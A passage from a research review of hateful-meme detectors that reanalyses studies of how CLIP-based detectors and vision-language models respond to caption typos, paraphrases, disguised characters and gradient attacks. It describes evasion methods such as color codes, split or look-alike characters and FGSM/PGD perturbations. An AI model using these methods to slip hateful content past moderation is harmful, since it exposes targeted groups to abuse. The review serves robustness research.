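| Typos | 68.0% / 69.8% | 71.0% / 68.8% | 70.6% / 68.8% |
| HotFlip | 72.8% / 70.8% | 71.2% / 71.6% | 71.0% / 71.2% |
| Universal triggers | 72.4% / 71.2% | 72.8% / 71.8% | 73.2% / 70.2% |
| Back-translation | 73.6% / 73.0% | 74.2% / 72.8% | 73.6% / 71.2% |

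The adapter improved accuracy in only three of the twelve pairs. Tong and colleagues nevertheless call MemeBLIP2 with the adapter the most robust of the detectors, because they compare losses. Averaging the individual results gives a different picture:

| Detector | Unedited accuracy | Average accuracy over the pairs | Average loss | Unedited AUROC | Average AUROC over the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
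| MemeCLIP | 74.4% | 71.3% | 3.1 | 83.4 | 81.2 |
| MemeBLIP2 | 75.7% | 72.0% | 3.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 |
| MemeBLIP2 with the adapter | 73.0% | 70.9% | 2.1 | 81.0 | 77.9 |

The adapter reduces the average loss from caption edits mainly by lowering accuracy on unedited memes, which falls by 2.7 points. Accuracy on edited memes is also about one point lower with the adapter, while AUROC on edited memes is the same. Another table in the study gives MemeBLIP2's unedited accuracy as 76.8%, which would make the drop on unedited memes even larger. Normal variation in training probably doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy, as MemeBLIP2's accuracy varied by only about half a point over three runs in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

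Accuracy loss alone is a misleading way to judge detectors, because a detector that classified every meme as not hateful would be 51% accurate before and after any edit, and so would lose nothing. The adapter does raise the lowest accuracy in the table, from 68.0% to 68.8%, but that is a difference of about four memes.

The evidence that MemeCLIP is more robust than MemeBLIP2 is also less clear than Tong and colleagues suggest. The average losses differ by 0.6 points, or about three memes, and MemeCLIP's worst loss is slightly larger (8.0 points against 7.7). The AUROC results support their claim better, since MemeBLIP2 loses about twice as much. Back-translation is the most harmful edit for MemeCLIP but the least harmful for MemeBLIP2, which is most vulnerable to typos.

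Part of their explanation for MemeCLIP's advantage is wrong. They credit CLIP's "trainable vision stack" and contrast it with the frozen image encoder in MemeBLIP2, but MemeCLIP keeps CLIP's encoders frozen too. They also argue that small changes to an image should hardly affect its embedding because, at the end of CLIP's training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights is close to zero. This doesn't follow, since a model that has correctly learned $y = 5x$ has a loss gradient of zero, but its output still changes by 5 whenever $x$ changes by 1. Their suggestion that CLIP's training data may have contained more misspelled text is more plausible. CLIP learned from 400 million noisy pairs from the web, and BLIP-2 from 129 million images that were selected more carefully.

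### Attacks that use CLIP's gradients

A second study attacked a CLIP-based detector on the Hateful Memes dataset and reported much larger losses. *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses two attacks that need access to the detector. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

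Here $x$ is the input and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The second attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps. The detector's F1 scores were:

| Input attacked | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Image | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| Text | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| Both | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The text attack lowered F1 slightly more than the image attack with FGSM, by less than half a point, and the two were practically equal with PGD. These scores don't support the abstract's conclusion that images are more vulnerable than text and that attacking them lowers F1 more. Image attacks may well have moved the embeddings further, as the study also found, but a larger movement doesn't necessarily change the detector's score more.

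Attacking both inputs was only about one point worse than attacking one. By contrast, in 2020 tests by Evtimov and colleagues, attacks on both inputs were by far the most effective against some detectors.

The same study retrained CLIP's encoders on attacked examples. These are the F1 scores when both the image and the text were under attack:

| Encoder retrained | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 61.1 |
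| Image encoder | 62.1 | 71.8 |
| Text encoder | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| Both | 69.9 | 71.4 |

None of the scores gets back to 75.0, although the abstract says the detector recovers completely only when both encoders are retrained. Retraining both encoders clearly helped most against FGSM, but retraining the image encoder alone worked just as well against PGD.

The text results may have little bearing on captions that people could write. FGSM and PGD change an input by small amounts, which is possible for pixels but not for letters, so researchers who use them on text usually change the token vectors instead. The altered vectors needn't correspond to real words. If this study did the same, the loss of 11 to 13 points shows how sensitive the detector is to changes in its text input, but not how well a misspelling or paraphrase would evade it.

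### Nobody seems to have tested redrawn captions

No published study appears to have redrawn edited captions in the images, run OCR on the results and tested a CLIP-based detector on them. Aggarwal and colleagues came closest in 2023, but their detectors weren't based on CLIP, and they didn't redraw captions with misspellings or paraphrases.

The closest evidence for a detector that uses CLIP features comes from Breiteneder and colleagues, who found that ordinary OCR errors lowered MOMENTA's F1 score by 11.3 points. No pair of edits lowered MemeCLIP's accuracy by that much. The datasets and measures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a test that skips OCR could miss a large part of the drop in performance.

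The missing test could also show less damage from typos than *Rainbow Noise* did, if OCR corrected some of them or a missing letter barely changed the image encoder's output. A paraphrase would give OCR no typos to correct, and the original wording would no longer be in the image to help the detector. Back-translation did not reduce MemeCLIP's performance when the original words were still visible, so that result is the most likely to change.

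## Do larger vision-language models resist the same edits?

Vision-language models also make more mistakes when someone disguises the words. The clearest evidence comes from Chinese text, where disguised characters made models miss about six more harmful messages in every hundred. Models scored very low on FBHM, the main meme benchmark, but its tests did not include a comparison of the same meme with and without a disguise.

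### What FBHM tests

*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, May 2026) started with 500 base memes and made ten versions of each, changing only the group it refers to: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants or disabled people. Of the resulting 5,000 memes, 67% are hateful. Two experts labeled the base memes independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.84).

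Each base meme illustrates one of 25 "functions", which are ways for a meme to express hate or to look hateful without being hateful. The functions fall into five categories of five: unusual picture formats, disguised text, visual metaphors, irony and other implied meanings, and harmless contrasts such as posts that oppose hate.

The disguised-text functions include odd fonts and letter case, misspellings, codes (such as the web color FF0000 for "red") and mathematical expressions (such as "cos 0" for "one"). They also include some hateful claims phrased as academic denials, though these aren't really disguised text.

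The disguises are in the image itself, and the models receive both the image and its OCR text. In this respect FBHM is closer to a real platform than *Rainbow Noise*, which edited only the extracted text.

### Low scores, mostly from false alarms

The test set has 3,000 hateful memes and 1,500 benign ones. If a model catches a share $r$ of the hateful memes and passes a share $s$ of the benign ones, then

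$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{2r + s}{3}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4r}{2r + 3 - s} + \frac{2s}{s + 3 - 2r}\right)$$

Bhaskar and colleagues report both scores, so we can solve for $r$ and $s$. The last two columns of this table come from that calculation. The three open models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, compared with about 0.4 billion for the version of CLIP in Hate-CLIPper.

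| Model (tested by May 2026) | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes | Macro-F1 on FBHM | Hateful FBHM memes caught | Benign FBHM memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, not tuned on memes | 68.33 | 45.99 | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL, tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.05 | 45.53 | 72% | 80% |
| InternVL3.5, tuned on Hateful Memes | 73.08 | 45.37 | 78% | 84% |
| Pixtral, tuned on Hateful Memes | 54.34 | 41.38 | 98% | 98% |
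| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.97 | 52.39 | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62 | 50.23 | 74% | 73% |

None of these models does much better on FBHM than flipping a coin, which would give a macro-F1 of about 49. Flagging every meme would give 40. The models flag benign memes about as often as hateful ones, and the tuned Qwen3-VL flags benign memes more often, so letting hateful memes through is not their main failure.

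Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts that work only on the older datasets. This is plausible, but they also designed the functions around structures that current models often get wrong, so some drop was inevitable. The overall scores are weak evidence about how the models handle disguised text, because only five of the 25 functions test it.

### Two opposite errors

To find out which memes were hard to classify, Bhaskar and colleagues used software that groups misclassified memes by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. They ran it on the errors of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3-VL model that had 32 labeled examples in its prompt.

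The largest group of hateful memes that Qwen3-VL missed was 35 that used color codes in place of words. The model presumably detected the code but didn't link it to the people it stood for. This is ordinary evasion, and a word filter would fail in the same way.

The largest category of false alarms was 44 benign memes with odd fonts or mixed letter case. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the OCR software garbles the friendly or neutral words but leaves the name of the group mentioned intact. If a caption says that the neighbors are enjoying their weekend and the model recognizes only "neighbors", it has no text showing that the meme is harmless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an error analysis of older and smaller vision-language models, also lists oversensitivity to keywords and failure to detect coded hate.

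Another part of the FBHM study fits this explanation. The researchers took 200 verdicts from their best model, covered one region of each meme at a time, and checked whether the verdict changed. Of the 100 "hateful" verdicts, 73 stayed the same whichever region was covered, compared with 40 of the 100 "not hateful" ones. Bhaskar and colleagues take the stability of the correct "hateful" verdicts as a sign that the model deeply understands the whole meme. A simpler explanation is that the model labels a meme hateful unless it detects evidence that the meme is harmless, so covering a region tends to push the verdict towards "hateful". If so, an edit that makes a caption hard to read could get a hateful meme flagged instead of helping it evade detection.

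The two GPT models' errors give less support to the idea that disguised text hides hate. None of their three largest groups of missed memes involves disguised spelling. Most contain irony or stereotypes in ordinary words, such as insincere compliments. Disguised text appears only among the models' false alarms.

### Are fonts really a blind spot?

Bhaskar and colleagues describe font changes as a structural blind spot of CLIP embeddings and tokenizers that persists in larger models, but their evidence is much too weak to support this claim.

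FBHM can show whether a model treats two groups differently in the same meme, because only the group changes, but it can't show the font's effect without a plain-font copy of each meme. The representative caption in the largest set of false alarms says that a group is "in full ass Sunday mode", and a mild swear word next to a group's name might trigger the model in any font. GPT-4.1-mini's largest set of false alarms has a similar problem. Its captions misspell a group's name and tell its members to "go back". These memes are labeled harmless, but a model could easily flag the same words when they are spelled correctly.

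The groups of errors are also small. Judging by its scores, Qwen3-VL raised roughly 1,000 false alarms, and the 44 memes are about 4% of them. Since each base meme has ten versions, those 44 could come from as few as five originals. The versions look almost the same, so software that sorts memes by similarity will group them. An unusual font on a single base meme could account for up to ten errors.

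CLIP only sorted the errors and made none of them. The captions in the tables mostly have mixed capitals and an occasional wrong letter, so they don't look badly garbled. CLIP's tokenizer converts everything to lowercase, so mixed capitals wouldn't affect a CLIP-based detector's text encoder.

Capital letters could affect a vision-language model, because its tokenizer usually preserves them. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), changing only the letter case of words in a prompt changed how much attention models paid to those words. Alternating capitals sometimes lowered accuracy. In vision-language models, the change also shifted attention from the image to the prompt. The tests didn't involve hate speech, but the same effect is a possible cause of FBHM's false alarms, separate from fonts or OCR.

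*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of fonts directly and found it was modest. It gave Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, two of the models in FBHM, the same questions as pictures of text in four fonts. The three standard fonts gave similar results, but a handwriting-style font lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.5% to 64.5%. Using pictures instead of typed text had a larger effect, since the model scored 76.0% on typed text. The models in FBHM also received the text extracted by OCR, which should reduce the effect of the font if the OCR worked.

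CLIP also responds to how words look. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) reports that changing the color of a printed word shifts its CLIP image embedding along a scale from negative to positive. The problem may be that these models respond to styling when they should ignore it.

### The same message with and without a disguise

In *SinoGlyphBench* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues made the comparison that FBHM lacks, though with Chinese messages instead of memes. They disguised 980 messages in two ways. One splits a character into its visible parts, a bit like writing "cl" for "d" in English. The other replaces the parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people who saw the disguised characters without context identified 99% of them.

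The twelve models in the test included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-32B. All received the messages as typed text, and the ten that accept images also received them as pictures. Across 176,916 comparisons, the disguises raised the models' miss rate on harmful messages by 6.1 percentage points and their false-alarm rate on other messages by 4.7 points. Some of those other messages were too ambiguous to judge, so not every false alarm was a clear mistake. Still, the controlled test produced both of the errors that Bhaskar and colleagues describe.

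When Wang and colleagues disguised the whole message, the share of harmful messages that the models missed rose by 12.5 percentage points. It rose by about 3 points on average when they disguised only the key words, such as an insult or a group's name, or only the words around them.

Disguising the context alone raised false alarms by 4.8 points, nearly the same as the 5.1 points from disguising the key words alone. This doesn't quite fit the FBHM explanation. If the cause were a surviving group name in a garbled context, disguising the context should have led to many more false alarms than disguising the key words. The models may simply treat odd writing as suspicious.

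Look-alike symbols did more harm in typed text, where the models kept 76.2% of their originally correct verdicts, than in pictures, where they kept 80.7%. That makes sense, because a look-alike symbol has a different character code from the letter it replaces but nearly the same shape. Splitting characters did more harm in pictures (78.1% kept) than in typed text (83.6%). Giving a model the image as well as the extracted text might therefore help with some disguises, although neither form was reliable by itself. Warning the models to expect disguised characters helped by only 1.0 to 1.5 points.

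A vision-language model can sometimes recover the intended word from a misspelling. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents, found that such models silently correct some spelling errors and leave others. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, found that they are much worse than people at correcting misspelled words in images. In tests with typed questions, *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that typos changed the answers of larger models more often than those of smaller ones. A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong, though, and the models in that study are now old.

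### What steering vectors fix

Bhaskar and colleagues also propose a way to improve a model's FBHM score with little data. At each layer, a vision-language model represents its input as a long vector, the hidden state. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and adds a learned steering vector to the hidden state:

$$h'_l = h_l + c\,\alpha_l v_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, $v_l$ is the steering vector, $\alpha_l$ is a learned strength for that layer, and $c$ is an overall strength that the researchers choose after training. The method learns only about 131,000 parameters.

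Training uses 500 FBHM memes (ten versions each of 50 base memes). It teaches the steered model to start its answer with the same probabilities as the original model does after seeing 32 labeled examples, and to give the correct label. Training on the correct label probably accounts for most of the improvement, because the untuned Qwen3-VL scores only 48.65 on FBHM with 32 examples in its prompt, and copying that behavior wouldn't raise the score to 73.

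These are the macro-F1 scores before and after steering:

| Model | FBHM | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, not tuned on memes | 45.99 → 72.78 | 68.33 → 69.79 |
| Qwen3-VL, tuned on Hateful Memes | 45.53 → 74.46 | 74.05 → 75.98 |
| Qwen3-VL, tuned on MAMI | 46.78 → 75.44 | 70.17 → 72.80 |
| Pixtral, tuned on Hateful Memes | 41.38 → 58.79 | 54.34 → 71.54 |
| InternVL3.5, tuned on Hateful Memes | 45.37 → 56.55 | 73.08 → 72.57 |

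Much of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. By the same calculation as before, the Qwen3-VL model tuned on Hateful Memes catches 86% of hateful memes, up from 72%, and flags 38% of benign ones, down from 80%. About three in five of the newly correct verdicts are on benign memes.

The gain probably comes largely from adaptation to FBHM. The training and test memes come from different base memes, but the same team made them to illustrate the same functions. Some functions also predict the label. In the sample of 200 verdicts, spread across the five categories, every meme from the picture-format and visual-metaphor categories was hateful. A model that learns to associate those categories with hate will score well on them without understanding the memes any better. On visual metaphors, the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL model tuned on Hateful Memes rose from 52.9% with 32 examples in its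 prompt to 91.6% with steering.

A fairer test would leave some functions out of training, such as all five kinds of disguised text, and check whether steering still helped with them. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report such a test. The closest substitute is the results on Hateful Memes, where Qwen3-VL gains at most three points. Pixtral's larger gain suggests that steering can also correct a general tendency to give one answer too often.

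The rival methods may have been weaker than they could have been. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained small add-on modules on the same 500 memes, but these barely changed the FBHM scores. The modules may have learned very little, because all three Qwen3-VL versions trained this way scored between 68.0 and 68.6 on Hateful Memes, almost the same as the untuned model. Better examples in the prompt might also help. *PEST* (Rizwan, Swain and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o a few labeled memes similar to the one it had to judge, along with explanations written by annotators, and GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 80.25 on the Hateful Memes test set.

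Steering reduced the main group of font-related false alarms from 44 memes to 14. The largest remaining group of missed memes consisted of 24 that used mathematical expressions in place of words. Some of these disguises may also be too obscure for people to understand, in which case they aren't evasive. A researcher who reviewed the steered model's verdicts rated 63% of its errors on disguised text as hard for a person to judge, but none of its correct verdicts as hard.

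### Models from the second half of 2026

No published study seems to have tested models released in the second half of 2026 on memes with altered captions. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 open models in November, including Qwen3.8-27B, on tasks that included deciding whether a meme is hateful, but it used unaltered memes from existing datasets.

Even unaltered memes were difficult for recent general-purpose models. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* used HarMeme to test models that were near the top of a leaderboard in April 2026, without training them on memes. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%.

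Newer models do much better on plain text. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on 24 and 25 September 2026 using HateCheck, the test suite that inspired FBHM. HateCheck has 3,728 short English texts, some with altered spelling. DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had balanced accuracies between 95.3% and 96.6%, where balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen it in training.

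It is also easy to wrongly blame altered spelling for a model's mistakes. Hy4 Preview failed to flag 32 hateful statements about women, nine of them with altered spelling, but it flagged the same statements, with the same alterations, when they were about any other group.

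## What do the failures show about text-image fusion?

A detector may miss an edited meme because it relied on a few caption keywords that the edit changed. It may instead have added up evidence from the caption and the picture without relating the words to what the picture shows. Or it may have compressed the caption into a single embedding that barely reflects the few words that decide the meaning. Keyword reliance explains much of the behavior of older detectors, but it can't fully explain that of CLIP-based ones, which also get a lot of information from the image. Published experiments don't clearly distinguish between the other two explanations.

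### What each explanation predicts

Let $s(v,t)$ be the detector's score for image $v$ and extracted text $t$. The score should be in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because converting it to a probability can make two separate effects appear to interact.

If the classifier relies on keywords, its score $s$ is roughly $g(t)$, a function of the caption $t$ alone. Misspelling a keyword should then lower the score a lot, while misspelling any other word or changing the picture should have little effect.

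When fusion is additive, as with concatenation followed by a linear head, the classifier's score is $s = f(v) + g(t)$, where $v$ represents the image and $t$ the extracted text. The image affects the score, but a given edit to the text changes the score by the same amount whatever the image is.

If the embedding blurs the decisive words, the detector should do worst on memes with long captions and small cues, and editing an unimportant word should move the score about as much as editing a decisive one. But misspelling a word that barely affects the embedding can't change the score much. Blurring therefore better explains why the detector misses unedited memes, or a hateful message surrounded by friendly words, than why removing one letter lets a meme evade it.

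Two pictures and two captions are enough to test for addition:

$$I = s(v_1,t_1) - s(v_1,t_2) - s(v_2,t_1) + s(v_2,t_2)$$

$I$ is zero if the detector only adds the separate contributions of text and picture, or if it doesn't use the picture. In the invented example with the tumbleweed and the crowd, concatenation gives $I = 0$ and align-fusion gives 2.56.

A detector can classify a hateful meme and its benign confounders in the Hateful Memes dataset correctly without relating the text to the image. For example, it could give one point each to the skunk picture and the caption "love the way you smell today", give none to the roses or the caption "skunks have a very particular smell", and flag any total above 1.5. It would then flag the insult, which totals two, and pass both confounders, which total one each. Correct classification therefore shows that the detector uses both inputs, but not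 that it relates them. Showing that requires a set like the tumbleweed and crowd memes, where each caption is cruel over one picture and kind over the other.

A detector that adds image and text features should still struggle across thousands of memes, because the same picture can make one caption cruel and another kind. That is probably part of why multiplying features helped Hate-CLIPper. *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) also reports that simply combining embeddings raised F1 by 9.9 points on hateful videos but struggled on the Hateful Memes dataset, particularly with benign confounders. Some of those errors may come from encoders that represent a meme and its confounder too similarly, since a detector that adds features can in principle handle confounders.

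For some tasks, adding up the separate evidence from image and text works nearly as well as relating the two. In *Token-Region Guided Cross-Attention Fusion for Multimodal Affect Interpretation*, Farazi and Reza (2026) classified Bengali memes as political or non-political. Concatenating image and text features gave a macro-F1 of 0.935, and a network that related words to image regions gave 0.940, a difference well within the variation between runs. A politician's face and a party's name are each good evidence that a meme is political, so there is less to gain from relating them. Farazi and Reza also tried adding a fixed bonus to the political score for every political keyword, but this lowered the macro-F1 of a text classifier from 0.861 to 0.831 because such words also occur in neutral or metaphorical captions.

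### Two ways to measure reliance on the caption

Researchers can train separate classifiers on the caption and on the image, or they can train a detector on both and then remove one. The two methods give very different accuracies on PrideMM, where Sharma and Patil used the first and Tong and colleagues used the second:

| Method | Caption and image | Caption only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate CLIP classifiers, with MemeCLIP for both inputs | 75.1% | 69.9% | 62.7% |
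| MemeCLIP with one input removed after training | 74.3% | 58.9% | 48.5% |

Performance falls by 5.2 percentage points without the picture under the first method and by 15.4 under the second. Without the caption, it falls by 12.5 and 25.8 points, respectively.

Removal exaggerates the dependence because it gives the classifier a kind of input that was absent from its training. MemeCLIP multiplies the picture's features by the caption's. If the picture is removed and the caption's features go straight to the classifier, the result is the same as multiplying them by a picture whose features all equal 1, which no real meme has.

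The invented align-fusion detector shows how caption-only scores can mislead. Its weights are $(-1,\ 0.5)$, and the "love" caption is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. Without a picture, the score is $(-1)(0.8) + (0.5)(0.6) = -0.5$, so the detector passes the caption. The "hate" caption, $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$, scores 1.1, so the detector flags it. Adding the tumbleweed picture reverses both decisions. The caption-only scores don't measure how much information the caption holds or how much the detector normally uses it.

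MemeCLIP's image-only AUROC on PrideMM is 0.483, slightly worse than random ranking, which looks like this kind of failure. MemeCLIP may rely mostly on the caption, as Tong and colleagues infer from the gap between 58.9% and 48.5%, but that gap is weak evidence for it.

Classifiers trained separately on captions and pictures show how much useful information each input holds, but a detector trained on both might ignore some of it. Replacing a meme's caption or picture with one from another meme, chosen at random, would be a fairer test of what a trained detector uses, because each input would be realistic even if the combination was odd.

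Even the comparison between separate caption and image classifiers isn't stable. In their earlier MemeTAG paper, Sharma and Patil reported AUROCs on PrideMM of 75.0 for captions and 80.7 for images. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, they report 75.9 and 68.7. The caption score hardly changed, but the image score fell by 12 points, so the caption classifier now scores higher.

### Reliance depends on the dataset and the encoder

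The more informative input also varies between datasets. These are AUROCs for CLIP classifiers that received only one input:

| Dataset | Caption only | Image only | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 63.0 | 79.6 | *Unpacking Hateful Memes* |
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 86.7 | 92.4 | *Unpacking Hateful Memes* |
| US politics | 67.9 | 68.5 | *Unpacking Hateful Memes* |
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 80.0 | 82.9 | Sharma and Patil |
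| PrideMM | 75.9 | 68.7 | Sharma and Patil |

The first three rows come from *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), which attributes the large gap on the Hateful Memes dataset to CLIP's ability to read the caption in the image. The 2020 baselines support that explanation, since their image encoder was not trained on pictures paired with text and the caption-only classifier won easily on the same dataset. The choice of encoder can therefore reverse the result on the same memes. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Makes Multimodal Meme Classification Reliable?*, examine fusion, encoders and reliance on each input in one large controlled study.

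An image-only score doesn't isolate the value of the scene either, because the words are printed on the image. Wagle, Khanal and Adhikari (2026), in *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026*, tried to separate the scene from the words in Nepali memes. They used OCR to find the printed words, blurred them, and left the extracted text unchanged. The image encoder was CLIP, and the text encoder was a multilingual model.

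| Input | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text only | 0.646 | 72.4% |
| Original image only | 0.595 | 67.9% |
| Image with words blurred out | 0.554 | 63.4% |
| Text and original image | 0.683 | 70.1% |
| Text and image with words blurred out | 0.644 | 70.1% |

With the printed words blurred, adding the image to the extracted text no longer improved macro-F1. Accuracy was identical with and without the printed words, so blurring only changed which class the errors fell in. The macro-F1 result therefore doesn't establish that the image's whole contribution came from a second copy of the caption. The reported accuracies are also consistent with a test set of just 134 memes, too few to measure a four-point difference reliably. CLIP knows little of the Devanagari script used for Nepali, and Wagle and colleagues found that the image-only model relied partly on how much text there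 was and how heavy it looked. The printed words may therefore have helped without CLIP reading them.

### Evidence for keyword reliance

The strongest evidence that detectors rely on keywords comes from detectors that don't use CLIP. *Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024) tested the same three detectors as the HateProof study, and examined the one that concatenates RoBERTa and ResNet features in the most detail.

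In one test, the researchers took 100 hateful memes that showed well-known people. They made image confounders by swapping the person for someone else, and text confounders by altering the caption with a text-generation tool. These are the RoBERTa and ResNet detector's macro-F1 scores:

| Training dataset | Image confounders | Text confounders |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| MAMI | 0.17 | 0.39 |
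| HarMeme | 0.42 | 0.45 |

After training on Hateful Memes, the detector responded much better to new words than to a new face, as expected if it relied on keywords. After training on HarMeme, there was almost no difference between the two. The detector may also have failed on the image confounders because ResNet, which learned to recognize everyday objects, couldn't tell one person from another. In that case, the detector would fail however well the fusion step worked.

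The researchers also calculated Shapley values, which divide a verdict among the inputs according to how much the score changes when each one is added. For just two inputs, the caption's share is

$$\phi_{\text{text}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(\text{text}) - f(\text{neither})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{image})\right]$$

where $f$ is the score when the detector has only the named inputs. The researchers did this with individual words and image patches, then added up the results. The text accounted for 83% of the total on average. When they added machine-written descriptions of the pictures to the training text, its share fell to 52%, but the detector also became less accurate on most tests.

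A high percentage for text is consistent with keyword reliance, but a balanced split doesn't show whether a detector relates the caption to the picture. Each gets 50% if the detector gives half a point for the caption and half for the picture, but also if it gives one point only when the two occur together, because Shapley values split a joint effect equally. The calculation also hides parts of the meme, which gives the detector unfamiliar inputs, as removing a whole channel does. In the calculation as Aggarwal and colleagues describe it, positive and negative values can cancel out, so patches that push the score in opposite directions would look unimportant.

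They also argue that text carries over between datasets but images don't. Meme detectors tested on a dataset they hadn't trained on scored about the same as text classifiers trained on ordinary hate speech. But most of these scores were between 0.44 and 0.54, and random guessing would score 0.47 to 0.50. Similar scores this close to chance are weak evidence that the two kinds of classifier rely on the same information.

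CLIP-based detectors also transfer poorly between datasets. Sharma and Patil trained four of them on PrideMM and tested them on the Hateful Memes dataset, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy. MemeCLIP and ISSUES both reached about 58%, HarMDetect 54.6%, and their own MemePIVOT 61.1%. Relying on keywords would produce this result, since words that signal hate in memes about the LGBTQ+ movement may be rare in a general collection, but so would relying on typical pictures or on the layout of a meme's text.

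### Do local features recover the decisive words?

MemePIVOT, which Sharma and Patil published in September 2026, is the most direct attempt to deal with blurring. A global branch uses CLIP's ordinary embeddings of the whole image and the whole caption. A local branch compares individual words with individual patches of the image:

1. CLIP's text encoder gives a vector for each piece of a word, and MemePIVOT averages the pieces to get a vector $q_i$ for each word. The image encoder supplies a vector $p_j$ for each patch.
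2. A text detector finds the printed words. The local branch drops patches that are mostly covered by text, while the global branch keeps the complete image.
3. After a trained layer adjusts the vectors, MemePIVOT calculates the cost $D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(q_i, p_j)$ of matching each word with each patch.
4. A method called unbalanced optimal transport finds a low-cost way to spread the words over the patches. Words and patches with no good match go to a "dustbin".
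5. A small network combines each word's vector with a weighted average of its matching patches, the difference between the two, and the amount that went to the dustbin.

In the tumbleweed meme, the word "people" should have no good match in the empty scene, so most of its matching weight should go to the dustbin. This gives the classifier a signal that the caption mentions something missing from the picture. The skunk meme is harder because matching "smell" with a skunk depends on whether CLIP's vectors associate the two.

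Each branch then produces an evidence score for each class. MemePIVOT adds 1 to each score and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. With two classes, the branch's uncertainty is 2 divided by the same sum. Evidence of 8 for hateful and 0 for benign gives a hateful probability of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while evidence of 1 and 0 gives a probability and an uncertainty of 0.67 each. A final network weighs the two branches using these probabilities and uncertainties, along with a measure of how much the branches disagree.

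Sharma and Patil added the components one at a time on HarMeme:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global branch only | 84.6% | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| With the local branch | 85.9% | 91.1 | 79.5 |
| With the evidence-based combination | 87.2% | 92.1 | 81.5 |
| With extra training for the matching | 88.0% | 92.9 | 83.7 |

The full system is 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the global branch alone, or about 12 memes out of 354. Adding the local branch gained only 1.3 points, about as much as the results varied between training runs, and slightly lowered AUROC. Most of the improvement came from the last two steps, the extra training for the matching and the new way of combining the branches. The extra training may have made the local features more useful, but the new way of combining the branches could have helped for other reasons. Testing a version that matches words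 with random patches would show how much the matching itself contributes.

### The MemeCF dataset

Sharma and Patil also built MemeCF, a collection of 9,895 memes whose classification depends on a small detail. In one harmless example, the caption "shoot them" appears over children holding video game controllers. Replacing the controllers with real guns would make the meme harmful.

GPT-5.5 labeled each meme, identified the decisive detail and proposed a minimal change that would reverse the label. Three other models checked the results, and people then reviewed the memes that passed. The collection's hate subset has 3,289 memes from PrideMM and the Hateful Memes dataset. The decisive detail is in the text for 85% of them, the image for 11%, and both for 4%.

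These percentages don't show that the text is hateful by itself. Changing a few words would make the skunk meme harmless, so a model could mark its text as decisive even though the insult also depends on the skunk. The detector results are consistent with hate depending on both text and image. On the hate memes, a CLIP classifier got 59.4% right with only the caption and 58.6% with only the image, compared with 55% for labeling every meme hateful. Detectors that used both did much better, with Hate-CLIPper reaching 71.1% and MemePIVOT 71.4%.

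Blurred embeddings may contribute to the errors, but they appear to play a modest role at most. If they were the main problem, MemePIVOT, which is built to find small details, should clearly beat Hate-CLIPper, which uses only global embeddings, on memes selected for such details. It led by 0.3 percentage points, or one or two memes out of 493, though its lead in AUROC was larger, at 78.2 against 76.9. The results also count against a strict form of keyword reliance, since the caption alone helped so little.

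None of these experiments tested MemePIVOT on captions edited to evade it. Its design could help or hurt against such edits. A misspelling might leave most of the other words' vectors intact, so the local branch could still use them. But that branch drops the image patches where the original words are printed, so if the extracted text is wrong, only the global branch can still use the caption as it appears in the image.

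### Why earlier studies found image attacks stronger

In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues found that attacks on the image did more damage than attacks on the caption, but in 2025, Tong and colleagues concluded that the caption was the greater weakness. The two studies used attacks of very different strength.

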